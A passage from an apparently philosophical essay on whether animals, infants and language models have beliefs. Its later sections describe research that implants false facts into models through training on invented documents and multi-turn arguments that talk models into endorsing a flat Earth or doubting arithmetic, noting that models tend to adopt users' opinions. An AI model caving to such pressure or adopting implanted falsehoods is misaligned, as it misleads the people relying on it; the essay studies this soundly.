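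Another experiment comes closer to Davidson's example of being surprised by an empty pocket. In *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions*, O'Madagain, Helming and colleagues (2022) tested whether apes look for more information when something contradicts a belief they already have. According to the review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, an ape or a child saw two boxes with windows and chose the one with the larger reward. The boxes then turned 90 degrees, and lenses in the other windows could make the larger reward look smaller. When the second view conflicted with the first, the apes and the five-year-olds peeked in from above before making a final choice, but the three-year-olds didn't.

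Three-year-olds can say what they think and what they have changed their minds about, so hardly anyone would deny that they have beliefs. If apes pass a test of whether they check their own beliefs and three-year-olds fail it, then passing that test can't be a requirement for having beliefs.

In a second part of the same study, a partner who had seen inside the boxes pointed to one of them. When the partner disagreed with their first choice, children of both ages checked again, but chimpanzees took no notice. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* reports a different result from a later experiment, in which 22 chimpanzees chose a box with or without evidence and then watched a competitor choose the other one, also with or without evidence. The chimpanzees changed their minds more often when only the competitor had evidence than when only they did.

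The difference was only just statistically significant (p = .043). Both animals' evidence also differed between the two situations. A chimpanzee that ignored its rival and held less firmly to a choice it had made without evidence would produce the same result. So it is still unclear how much a chimpanzee learns from another animal's disagreement.

### Looking where someone else will look

Psychologists who ask whether a creature without language can understand false beliefs have mostly studied infants. Infants can't tell us where someone will look for a toy that was moved while that person was away, so researchers watch the infants' eyes. In some tests they measure how long infants look at an event, assuming that infants look longer at what they didn't expect. In others they record where a child looks just before somebody acts.

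*Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (Zimmer, 2025) reviews the early results, which were very encouraging. Infants looked longer when people acted against their own beliefs, even false ones. In an influential 2007 study, Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra reported that 25-month-olds looked in advance to where a person with a false belief would go. If two-year-olds and younger infants could do this, the concept of belief would come well before the ability to talk about beliefs, and perhaps before language altogether.

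Later attempts to repeat these findings have mostly failed. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, failed to reproduce the 2007 result, first with 48 two- to three-year-olds and then with 78 children of the original age. In *Is Implicit Theory of Mind a Real and Robust Phenomenon?*, only one of four well-known anticipatory-looking tasks worked reliably when repeated with the original materials. Kaltefleiter (2022) gave another such task to the same 185 children at ages two, three and four, and they did not look to the right place more often than expected by chance at any age.

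Two of the researchers who ran the 2007 study also worked on the most direct test of it. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, showed the original films to 160 two-year-olds. Only about half of the children looked to the right place even when they could predict what would happen without considering anybody's beliefs. The films therefore can't show whether two-year-olds understand false beliefs, and the researchers drew no conclusion either way. They did conclude that an important piece of evidence for this understanding in infants had been lost.

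Psychologists on both sides of the dispute then formed a collaboration called ManyBabies2 and designed a new cartoon. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports how 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, and 703 adults responded to it. One character chases another through a tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y, with a box at each exit. The chased character hides in one box and then moves to the other. Sometimes the chaser sees the move, and sometimes it is away and sees nothing after the other character enters the tunnel. While the chaser is inside the tunnel, the researchers record which exit the viewer is watching.

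Viewers only have to distinguish a chaser that knows where to go from one that doesn't, which is easier than recognizing that a chaser has a false belief. Adults clearly made the distinction, looking more at the exit next to the hidden character when the chaser knew the character was there. Toddlers did the opposite, spending a larger share of their time looking at that exit when the chaser was ignorant, according to the full manuscript in Zimmer's thesis. The toddlers' data were about 21 times more probable if the chaser's knowledge made a difference than if it didn't. The researchers could learn very little from where toddlers looked first.

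Nobody has a good explanation for this. The toddlers had no trouble predicting the chase in simpler trials, so they could follow at least some of the cartoon. The researchers had warned in advance that if toddlers failed, the method might be the reason, since a child may know something that her eye movements don't reveal.

Other methods still give positive results. In *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (Woo, 2022), 118 fifteen-month-olds watched one character who wanted a toy and two others who each opened a box. The toddlers preferred the character who opened the box containing the toy if both had seen it move, and the one who opened the box where it used to be if neither had, as though they gave that character credit for trying to help. This fits an understanding of false belief, but toddlers could also do it by linking each character with the place where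 that character last saw the toy.

Moll, Ni and Stekeler (2022) suggest that children come to understand beliefs in two steps. Infants and toddlers first learn to respond suitably to someone who is mistaken. They can't reflect on that person's view and judge that it misrepresents the world until preschool age. If this is right, infants have part of what Roskies called the robust concept of belief, but acquire the rest only after learning to talk.

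This weakens one of her objections to Davidson, that infants may have the robust concept before they have a language. But it strengthens her other objection, because the less two-year-olds understand about false beliefs, the clearer it is that they can believe a ball is under the bed without that understanding.

Much the same is true of apes. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes a game in which a chimpanzee and a competitor took turns choosing from three buckets. Both had watched food go into one bucket, but only the chimpanzee had seen food go into another. When the competitor had chosen first, out of the chimpanzee's sight, the chimpanzee avoided the bucket they both knew about, since that food was probably gone. It had evidently kept track of what the competitor had seen.

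Chimpanzees do less well when the competitor sees things wrongly. In *Differing views*, two sticks of food were the same size, but one looked longer from the competitor's side. Chimpanzees at first seemed to predict that the competitor would take that stick, but it also looked more attractive to the chimpanzees themselves. When the experimenters made the sticks equally attractive to the chimpanzees, they no longer predicted the competitor's choice, whereas six-year-old children could work out what someone with a mistaken view would do.

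According to *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, a 2020 overview, chimpanzees look in advance at the place where someone falsely believes an object to be. But this evidence comes from the same kind of test that has proved unreliable with toddlers, so we should be about as cautious with it as with the toddler results.

### People who have lost language or are still building one

Studies of adults with severe aphasia, a loss of language through brain damage, test whether people can still think after losing grammar. In 2000, Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal described a man known as S.A., who still had some single words but could no longer understand or produce sentences. He could work out the causes of events, and he passed tests of whether he understood other people's false beliefs. Five years later, Varley and other colleagues reported on three men who couldn't use grammar to tell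 who had done what to whom in a sentence. But they could do subtractions, in which the order of the numbers matters, and sums with brackets.

Adults like these are evidence against the idea that thinking about beliefs means silently forming English sentences. Davidson never held that view, and he could point out that these men had all spoken a language for decades before they lost it. They may have needed language to acquire the concept of belief, though not to keep it. To find out, we need to study people who grew up without much language.

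In the late 1970s, schools for deaf children in Nicaragua brought together many children who had no common sign language, and they began to create one. Younger children learned it from them and made it richer. In a 2009 study, Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas compared signers who had learned the language at these different stages. The older signers, by then adults, had few signs for thinking or knowing. Most of them failed a false-belief test that used pictures and required hardly any language, while the younger signers did better. Over the next two years, some of the older signers learned more signs for mental states, and their understanding of false beliefs also improved.

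The groups were small, and the signers may have needed a lot of conversation as well as the new signs. But the older signers had spent more than twenty years among other people without learning to understand false beliefs in the way the test required. This is the best evidence in Davidson's favour that I know of, because it suggests that the robust concept of belief depends on language, at least for most people.

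The Nicaraguan study is a much bigger problem for Davidson's other premise, that having beliefs requires understanding that they could be wrong. The older signers could tell each other what they had seen and where they were going, so it would be absurd to say that they had no beliefs until they passed a test with pictures. Davidson could answer that they already understood, in some simpler way, that they could be wrong. Perhaps they did, but then he would be relying on a weaker concept of belief, and the study gives no reason to think that this weaker concept requires language.

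### Is "belief" only a convenient description?

Davidson could accept every result about the chimpanzees and still deny that they believe anything. He would say that psychologists who write about chimpanzees' beliefs are using a convenient description, like the one in his example of the heat-seeking missile, and that its success is no evidence of what is in chimpanzees' heads.

We can test the comparison by changing the circumstances. Suppose a simple heat-seeking missile is following a flare. If it believed the flare was an aeroplane, it should turn away when given good evidence that it wasn't. It keeps going because it can't use such evidence, so describing it in terms of beliefs quickly leads to wrong predictions. Describing the chimpanzees in terms of beliefs still worked when the experimenters reversed the order of the clues, removed a box and produced a stone.

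We could invent a rule afterwards that fits all five experiments without mentioning beliefs, but it would have to include something like "leave a box if it turns out to contain an inedible thing that could have made the noise". An animal that follows this rule has to register what could have made the noise and use that to decide where to look for food, so it isn't obvious what having a belief would add.

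Davidson might say that it leaves out the idea of being wrong, and that he would say the same if chimpanzees passed twenty more tests of this kind. That is consistent, but it means the missile example doesn't support his argument. The argument depends entirely on his premise that a believer must know what a belief is, and we have found no good reason to accept it.

The experiments show less about what exactly the chimpanzees believe. In Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*, Christopher Krupenye, who studies animal minds at Johns Hopkins University, said that he was agnostic about this and that they may think mainly in pictures. A picture can easily show an apple in a box, but it is harder to see how one could show that no apple is there, or that the stone made the noise. Further experiments could narrow this down. For example, if a chimpanzee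 heard a rattle, found a nut in the box and kept searching, we would have some reason to think it had expected an apple and not just food.

Whether the chimpanzee's state counts as a belief depends on which account of belief we accept. Dennett would say it does, because treating the chimpanzee as a rational agent with beliefs lets us predict what it will do. Dretske required an integrated set of representations acquired partly through learning, and a chimpanzee that knows how stones sound seems to have one. Brandom could grant it a belief in the same sense that he grants one to a dog, but he would add that nobody can ask it to defend its choice of box. Schleihauf told Scientific American that humans are special because "we give and ask for reasons." These philosophers could all agree with Davidson about which box the chimpanzee will choose next, so more experiments with boxes are unlikely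 to settle their dispute.

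## Do language models have a connected web of beliefs?

The chimpanzees at Ngamba Island could combine the few things they knew about stones, rattles and food. A language model, by contrast, can state a great many facts. It is an AI system that developers train to predict text and usually train further to answer requests. When asked, it will say that oaks are trees, and that trees burn, have roots and need water. Davidson thought the dog lacked beliefs of this kind. If having beliefs only required producing enough true sentences about trees, language models would meet the requirement better than most people.

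A forestry textbook contains thousands of true sentences about trees, but it doesn't believe them. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of tracks in the snow. We can learn from them which animals passed by, but the snow doesn't know anything about wildlife.

The beliefs in a web also have to be connected. Mrs. T could still say that McKinley was assassinated, but not that he was dead. A language model can easily answer whether McKinley is dead, though it may answer differently when the question is reworded. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) describes earlier research that found models fairly consistent when researchers reworded or translated questions about simple facts, and less consistent on controversial topics. We need to know whether a model's answers agree because something in the model connects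 them.

### Four standards

A language model turns each word or part of a word into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers. Each layer adjusts the numbers, partly by using information from earlier words. The model then uses the last list to calculate how probable each next word is. A good model makes "Louisiana" very probable after "New Orleans is in". Researchers can read all the numbers the layers produce, called activations, whereas nobody can read Nora's brain in comparable detail.

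Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose looking among these activations for something that marks sentences as true or false. They think it is more helpful to call such a state a belief the better it meets four standards:

- *Accuracy*: the state usually marks true sentences as true, on subjects where we would expect the model to know. "Paris is the capital of France" is a fair test, but "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" isn't.
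- *Coherence*: the marks fit together. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same mark as "the dog is to the left of the cup".
- *Uniformity*: the same kind of state marks truth on different subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers.
- *Use*: the model relies on the state when it answers. Suppose researchers alter the state so that it marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model then advises someone to go out in the rain with a newspaper instead of an umbrella, it was using that state.

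Of the four, coherence is the closest to what holists require. It also applies to degrees of belief. If a model is 90 per cent confident that Paris is in France and 80 per cent confident that Proust was a French author, its confidence in both together should be between 70 and 80 per cent. We can test for coherence without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model that is 80 per cent sure it is even shouldn't also be 80 per cent sure it is odd.

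By these standards, a system with exactly one belief would do very badly, since it couldn't combine that belief with others or have beliefs on several subjects. This result doesn't independently support belief holism, because Herrmann and Levinstein chose their standards partly to suit people measuring beliefs. They call uniformity a practical requirement. If a model tracked truth differently for every subject, they would grant that it had beliefs in some sense, but we would have no systematic way to read them.

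### Looking inside

The usual tool for finding these states is a probe, a small separate program that predicts from a model's activations alone whether the sentence that produced them was true. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that did this well, but their sentences included no negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negations to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, about the same as guessing. The probes had relied on something that correlated with truth only in the original sentences.

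Later probes have done better. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that uses activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B to tell clearly true statements from clearly false ones with 94 per cent accuracy. A model may therefore give a wrong answer even though its activations contain the information that the answer is wrong. But that information could be like an English speaker's stored rules of grammar, which Stich refused to call beliefs because they have so little contact with the rest of what a person thinks. To count as a belief, the information has to affect what the model does.

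Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested for all four standards in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*. (The heads are attention heads, which move information from one word to another.) Large models did well on accuracy. When the researchers pushed activations along the direction a probe identified with truth, the models' behaviour reliably changed, which is evidence of use. Probes trained on varied subjects found directions that worked across those subjects, so there was also some uniformity. The models' coherence was only moderate.

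Models therefore do worst on coherence, the standard that matters most to a holist. They may still have a web of beliefs, since people aren't perfectly coherent either. Nobody has used a probe to read a person's beliefs, so we can't compare people's coherence with models' on the same measure. Some of the measured incoherence may come from the probes rather than the models.

*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) found that models tended not to retract wrong answers that their internal states marked as correct. When researchers altered these states so that a model no longer "believed" its answer, it was more likely to check the answer and retract it. This makes the state more like a belief than like a stored rule of grammar, which doesn't normally affect whether someone admits a mistake.

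Friedman and Duede (2026) report in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that Simon Goldstein and Levinstein think it is better to start by looking inside a language model than by studying its behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have internal representations according to several theories of representation. They add that we have less behavioural evidence about models than about people, but "perfect internal access" to models. They also think it is unclear whether models use their representations of truth in the way beliefs require.

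Friedman and Duede prefer to start with behaviour. Following the philosopher Michael Bratman, they distinguish believing something from accepting it for a purpose. A lawyer who privately thinks her client is guilty may act throughout the trial as though he were innocent. Her acceptance could guide what she does, fit with other things she accepts and cover many subjects, so it could meet most of the four standards. To learn that she doesn't believe he is innocent, we would have to see what she says over dinner, or whether new evidence affects her. A probe that reads one kind of state in one kind of prompt can't distinguish belief from acceptance. It could also miss beliefs that a model, like many people, stores in fragments and uses only in certain situations.

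This is a good reason to test models in many situations, but not a reason to ignore what is inside them. Friedman and Duede themselves want to combine such tests with the study of models' internals. Anyone who thinks of beliefs as sentences in the head, as Fodor did, will still want to know what produces the behaviour.

### Sixteen questions about one patient

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked whether a single degree of belief could explain what a model says and does in response to different prompts. They tested nine models: DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and three sizes of Gemma 3. Each model received 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and what result a social science experiment would produce.

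The researchers asked 16 questions about each case. Three were about how likely something was, and 13 called for a decision. Some of the decisions were bets. Suppose a bet wins *r* points if the patient has the disease and loses one point if not. If the probability of disease is *z*, the expected gain is *rz* − (1 − *z*), which is positive when *z* is greater than 1/(*r* + 1). With *r* set at 2, 4, 9 and 19, the thresholds are 33.3, 20, 10 and 5 per cent. So a model that puts the probability of disease at 30 per cent should turn down the first bet and accept the other three. It should make the same four choices if the prompt gives the thresholds directly or describes missing a case as *r* times as bad as a false alarm.

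Smolin and Wilder then estimated *z* for each case from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For yes-or-no decisions, they assumed that

log odds of "yes" = *a* + *b* × (log odds of *z*)

where *a* and *b* could differ from question to question but *z* had to be the same for all 16. The larger *b* is, the more strictly the decision follows the belief. If the threshold is one third and *z* is 50 per cent, a model with *b* = 1 says yes two times in three, whereas a model with *b* = 10 says yes about 999 times in a thousand.

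For the more capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In the best models, the answer to a single question asking for a probability was over 90 per cent as useful as all the other answers together. Weaker models were much less predictable, and they often needed a higher degree of belief to take a bet than to make an equivalent decision that the prompt didn't call a bet. GPT-5.6 Terra showed hardly any such difference.

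An interpretationist should count this as evidence of belief, but it isn't yet evidence of a web. A simple medical program that calculates a risk score and compares it with a threshold would pass the kidney test perfectly, even though it would be little more than an elaborate thermostat. Unlike the program, the best models could do this in all three areas. When Smolin and Wilder fitted their equation to two of the areas, it still predicted decisions well in the third. They found a connection between one belief and many decisions. They didn't test whether a model that thinks a patient has kidney disease also expects the other things the disease makes likely, as a web would require.

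### Can conversation dislodge 2 + 2 = 4?

In Quine's web, we are slowest to give up central beliefs, such as beliefs about arithmetic, because so much else depends on them. Sokol and colleagues tested whether language models protect such beliefs. In conversations of 20 turns, they tried to talk models out of five beliefs: that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth is round, that evolution happened, that people landed on the Moon, and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They appealed to friendship and trust, raised general doubts about whether a language model can know anything, and turned the model's own concessions against it, but offered no evidence about arithmetic or Spain. A model failed if it endorsed the false claim or openly suspended judgement about the true one.

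All eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, gave in, typically after three to eight turns. Eight successors from February 2026, among them GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, often resisted the appeals to friendship but eventually gave in to the sceptical arguments. Sokol and colleagues observe that the models kept their position while they could answer the last objection and gave up when they no longer could. A person might say, "I can't answer that, but two and two are still four," but no model responded this way when it gave up.

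The test was severe because the researchers held five conversations with each model about each belief, and recorded a failure at a given turn if the model gave way there in any of the five. That gave the model 100 opportunities to fail. If it had only a 1 per cent chance of giving way at each turn, and the turns were independent, it would give way at least once about 63 per cent of the time. The turns weren't independent, because each challenge built on the last, but the calculation shows that we can learn little from one failure about how firmly a model usually holds a belief. The researchers also didn't try the same conversations on people. Nor did they try them on beliefs that a model should find easy to give up, so we can't tell whether models protect arithmetic more than they protect trivia.

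Giving up a central belief is also compatible with having a web of beliefs. Quine thought we could give up even a law of logic if we changed enough else to fit. He would expect other beliefs to change with it, and to some extent GPT-4o's did. After it had agreed that the Earth was flat, it explained that ships disappear into haze instead of sinking below the horizon, and that the sun circles overhead like a lamp. It seems to have known what would follow from a flat Earth. But a novelist could write the same passage without believing it. The researchers excluded answers that were openly hypothetical, though they accept that a model could have been playing along without saying so.

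### Changing one fact

Researchers can also change one fact stored in a model and check whether the model revises what follows from it. If it does, the fact was part of a web. A model that only repeats the new sentence is like Stich's Paul, who had a sentence about negentropy flowers in his head but no related beliefs. Early studies of this kind mostly checked whether a model could repeat the new fact and draw a few simple conclusions from it.

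In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B one of 24 false facts at a time, such as that people normally bake cakes at 450 °F (about 230 °C) rather than 350 °F (about 175 °C). They used three methods. The first was a persuasive instruction at the start of the conversation. The second, which they call mechanistic editing, made precise changes to the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. The third was further training on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treated the false fact as true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

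The researchers then asked the model to write code for a smart oven and to answer questions about safety rules in commercial bakeries. They also asked it to estimate how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on the baking temperature because hotter ovens wear out differently. Later, they either told the model that someone had trained it on something false or had another model argue with it for four turns.

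| Method | Did the model apply the false fact to related questions? | Did it keep to the fact when challenged? |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | Usually | Often not |
| Mechanistic editing | Rarely | Rarely |
| Training on documents | Usually | Usually, unless the fact was blatantly false |

Mechanistic editing often changed one consequence of a fact and left the others unchanged. Training on documents worked much better, and could also change distantly related beliefs. A model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, instead of the square, changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. In a separate test with Qwen3-32B, giving the model more time to think hardly changed the implanted beliefs.

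Slocum and colleagues' documents described a whole world in which the false fact was true, with supporting background and some of its consequences. The new belief's effect on distant ones is therefore weaker evidence of a web than it first appears. The documents had to supply these details because, as Quine would have recognised, the bare fact doesn't settle what else would change. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, for example, the year might be a different length, or something else might keep it the same. A belief seems to take hold in a model when it comes with many others. This is roughly what holists about belief would predict, although repetition in the documents also helped.

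The model's existing beliefs also mattered, since false facts were harder to implant when they contradicted basic science or history. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, yet when the researchers gave it a text containing the law and asked what was wrong, it could identify the law as false. People also sometimes use one belief in one situation and a conflicting one in another. In a model, though, a probe might help explain the conflict. A probe designed to detect implanted falsehoods in Llama 3.1 8B picked out most of them, but it couldn't distinguish the most plausible ones from things the model had learned in the ordinary way. The researchers point out that the model doesn't necessarily disbelieve the falsehoods the probe picked out, since the probe may have detected some quirk of the invented documents.

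More recently, Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train a single model to believe any fact they put in a special place in its prompt. They mainly used Qwen3-8B and trained it on documents about up to 10,000 false facts, putting each document's fact in the prompt. They then tested the model on new facts, counting a success only when it acted on the fact without mentioning where the fact had come from. On simple questions, the success rate was 9 per cent before training, 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after training on 10,000. Between 100 and 10,000 facts, each tenfold increase added about ten percentage points.

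These beliefs held up less well under challenge than ones the researchers had trained into a model individually. They also disappear when someone deletes a line from the prompt, so they look more like the lawyer's acceptance than like Nora's belief about the milk. But a second tool for reading activations found hardly any sign that the model was treating the facts as false.

Training models in depth on a single false fact also made them worse at telling real things from invented ones such as the Ondari River. The false fact gave them no reason to change these other beliefs, so this is not the kind of dependence between beliefs that holists need. If Nora decided that cakes bake at 450 °F and then became unsure which rivers exist, we would suspect a problem with her brain rather than conclude that her beliefs were well connected.

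These experiments test whether beliefs are connected, so they bear more on belief holism than on content holism. A content holist would say that when the model gains a new belief about cakes, the content of its other beliefs about cakes changes slightly. No experiment of this kind could show whether that is true, because the model could give the same answers to all our other questions whether or not the content had changed.

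### Do the rules of belief apply?

Suppose a model does contradict itself about gravity. We could call it irrational, as we might call Nora if she believed both that her flatmate was moving out and that he was staying. Or we could say that it is arational, meaning that rules about consistent belief don't apply to it at all. Hofweber and colleagues illustrate the difference with a toaster, which is arational because it has no beliefs to make consistent. They conclude that the rules apply to some language models and not to others. Their argument has roughly these steps:

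1. A belief is defective if it is false, whatever else may be good about it. Imagining is different, since there is nothing wrong with imagining something false.
2. What counts as a defect in a model's internal states depends on what training selects them for.
3. The first stage of training, called pre-training, selects them only for predicting text.
4. So a model that has only been through pre-training has no beliefs, even if it contains an accurate picture of the world.
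5. Further training can reward a model for being truthful. Its internal states then have truth as a standard, so they can be beliefs.

Step 2 is the doubtful one. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that evolution selected our ancestors for having descendants, not for having true beliefs, yet we have true beliefs because they are useful. If selection for something other than true beliefs can produce human believers, it is hard to see why training to predict text couldn't produce believers too. Hofweber and colleagues could answer that natural selection sometimes favoured states *because* they were true. But training might equally favour a state that represents Paris as being in France because its accuracy helps the model predict what people write about Paris.

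The last step also has a problem. The people who rate a model's answers can reward only what seems truthful to them, and they may prefer answers that agree with them. Sokol and colleagues mention this preference as a likely reason models adopt their users' opinions. If so, further training gives a model's states a mixture of standards, and it isn't obvious that truth is the standard that matters.

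We could also avoid arguing about the word "belief" by using the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's term "belief*", which lets us talk about belief-like states in machines without claiming that they are just like ours. We could say that Llama believes* that cakes bake at 450 °F, and then list its tendencies to write recipes with that temperature, use it in estimates and defend it in argument. A dispositionalist might say that this list tells us everything we wanted to know. But the term doesn't specify how many of these tendencies a state must have, so anyone who uses it still has to say whether a sentence like Paul's would qualify.

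### The network, the character or the conversation?

It is harder to say whose belief changed when GPT-4o agreed that the Earth was flat than when Nora changes her mind. The believer might be the network, meaning the weights that all the model's users share. It might be the character that training has taught the network to play, usually a helpful assistant. Or it might be the network together with the text of one conversation.

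Smolin and Wilder tried to measure the difference between the network and a conversation. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason several times about the same case, such as how likely a certain player was to be the werewolf. They stopped each piece of reasoning before the model gave a probability, then asked for one several times. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before them. So two conversations could end up with different beliefs despite starting with the same weights and evidence. But answers from one conversation usually helped to predict answers from another.

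How we interpret the experiments on implanted and abandoned beliefs depends on what we count as the believer. Sokol and colleagues began each of their five attempts in a new conversation, and each time the models at first rejected the false claim. If the network is the believer, it never stopped believing that the Earth is round. Training on documents changes the weights, so an implanted belief about cakes remains in every later conversation, while a fact in the prompt affects only the conversation that contains it.

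It is hard to attribute a connected web of beliefs to the network itself, because it can write equally well as an astronomer or as someone who thinks the Earth is flat. If everything it can write expressed a belief, it would believe nearly every claim and its opposite. Sokol and colleagues also describe research in which probes could detect what a model attributed to different characters in a story. This suggests that a network can keep track of what the astronomer thinks without thinking it. A novelist can do the same, but she also has opinions of her own. The closest equivalent in a language model is the opinions of the assistant character. Hofweber and colleagues' argument also supports treating the assistant as the believer, since the training that rewards truthfulness helps to form that character. But someone can persuade the assistant to take a different view, and then we have to decide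 whether the same character has changed its mind or another has taken its place.

A single conversation has a definite beginning and a fairly consistent point of view, but it is very short. A standard language model remembers nothing from one conversation to the next, whereas Nora still believes there is milk in the fridge while she is asleep. More importantly for a holist, a few pages of text can't contain a web of beliefs. If the model says that the cat went up the oak, nearly everything that makes this a claim about an oak comes from the weights, including the information that oaks are trees and that trees burn. Davidson's compartments of the mind had to overlap for the same reason. So if a conversation has beliefs of its own, the holist must count what the network has stored as part of the believer, even though thousands of other conversations use the same store at the same time.

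## Can a language model give reasons and answer for them?

Suppose Nora describes an old coin to a language model and asks whether it is copper. The model says it probably is, because it is reddish. When she adds that a magnet picks the coin up, the model withdraws its claim, since copper isn't magnetic. If her flatmate had said the same, we would say he had given a reason for his claim and then withdrawn the claim when she challenged it. But the model may have no record of the conversation tomorrow, and if Nora has already paid too much for the coin, it is hard to see how she could hold the model responsible.

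In Brandom's theory, making a claim is a move in a game of giving and asking for reasons. His followers disagree about whether language models can play this game.

### Two readings of inferentialism

Brandom (2025), in *Articulating the Structure of Reasons*, describes a kind of content that consists in the roles sentences play as premises and conclusions. Taken alone, this account seems to favour attributing such content to language models. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, argue that models pick up these roles from text. A model can go from "this is an apple" to "this is a fruit" without being given a rule about apples. Engineers built logic into older AI programs but had trouble adding everyday inferences. Language models learn everyday inferences from examples, and whatever logic they have develops from those inferences, which is the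 order Brandom's theory would lead us to expect.

"LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons" takes the opposite view, and Sambrotta (2026) defends and extends it in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*. On this view, sentences have content only within a practice in which people treat each other as committed and entitled to what they say. A model's sentences may fit the pattern of good inferences, but that isn't the same as following a rule. Sambrotta thinks the model has mastered only statistical norms about which words follow which.

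Both sides accept that content depends on inferential role and that there must be a difference between correct and incorrect inferences. They disagree about whether training can make a model subject to that difference. Arai and Tsugawa think that human feedback does this. In a common method, people compare two answers to the same request, and developers train a second model to score answers so that the gap between two scores predicts which answer people will prefer. If the gap is *d*, the predicted chance that they prefer the higher-scoring one is 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), which is 50 per cent when there is no gap and about 88 per cent when the gap is 2. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers without letting its writing change too much. Arai and Tsugawa treat a bad rating as a sanction in Brandom's sense, like the beating his imaginary tribe gives to anyone who enters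 the hut without a leaf.

Sambrotta replies that when we correct a child, we treat her as having taken on a commitment that she now has to defend or give up, rather than just sorting her remarks into good and bad ones. Rating a model's answer involves much less than this, because the rating applies to the whole answer. If people prefer an answer because it is polite, training may also reward a false claim in it.

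This difference is real, but it seems to be one of degree. Raters could mark each claim separately, and a busy father may only frown when his daughter calls a fox a dog. Pointing out that the model learns from statistics tells us only how it learned. We could also describe a child's learning as changes in the connections between her neurons, without mentioning norms. We would still have to find out what the model or the child had learned.

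Arai and Tsugawa conclude that truth, for a model, is settled in its exchanges with people. They imagine replacing every "apples are red" in a model's training text with "apples are rainbow-coloured", and expect the model would come to believe the new sentence. On their view, if the raters also accepted it, it would be true for the model that apples are rainbow-coloured. Brandom's own account doesn't allow this, since he distinguishes between a cloth being red and everyone thinking it is. It would be more natural to say that people had misled the model about apples.

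### One answer about AI companions

Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, tried keeping score of an actual model. In November 2025, Muhammad asked Claude Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic, whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. The answer was short, and Muhammad found four commitments in it:

1. Adults should generally be free to choose their relationships and technologies.
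2. AI companions can give "genuine comfort" to isolated or anxious people.
3. They also carry risks, such as dependency, social withdrawal and loss of privacy.
4. A ban would therefore be disproportionate, and governments should regulate them instead.

In the first probe, Muhammad changed the vocabulary, asking the model to reconsider in terms of "emotional dependency", "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". The model agreed that these were serious concerns but said they only strengthened the case for regulation, since we regulate social media and dating apps rather than ban them. Muhammad objects that the first commitment relied on users choosing freely, which we can no longer take for granted if companies are exploiting lonely people. The comparison with social media also doesn't explain why regulation is the right response to exploitation.

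In the second probe, the model had to suppose that long-term studies had found that companions increase withdrawal and worsen mental health. This finding was meant to conflict with its second commitment. The model acknowledged the conflict and said that a ban would become more defensible if the harm were severe and widespread, but it never said that its claim about comfort had been false. Muhammad concludes that the model described how a rational speaker would revise her view but did not revise its own.

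The first probe found a real gap in the model's reasoning, but I don't think the second shows much. Suppose 20 out of 100 users feel better and 80 feel worse. Companions then do harm on the whole, but they can still comfort isolated people, so the model didn't need to withdraw that claim. Answering with an "if" also made sense, because the prompt had asked the model to suppose something. Even if we read the prompt as reporting real studies, a good scorekeeper needn't accept a claim just because someone makes it. For example, Ben waited to hear Carla's reason when she said that the cloth was green.

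Muhammad also considers the objection that many people would have answered as the model did. Muhammad replies that a person belongs to a practice in which others can later remind her of what she said and hold her to it, whereas nothing holds Claude to its earlier answers. But if that is the difference, the probes did not decide the matter. Even if the model had said, "My earlier claim was false", Muhammad could still have answered that nothing held it to the withdrawal.

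One conversation can show that we can read a model's answer as a set of commitments, and that a model can discuss a change of mind sensibly without clearly changing its mind. We can't tell from one conversation how often this happens, and since nobody asked a person the same questions, we also can't tell whether people would do better.

### Dogs and cogs

Davidson had doubts about talking computers long before there were language models. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a test in which an interrogator types questions to a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. In "Turing's Test" (1990), Davidson simplified the test by removing the person and asking the interrogator only whether the computer thinks.

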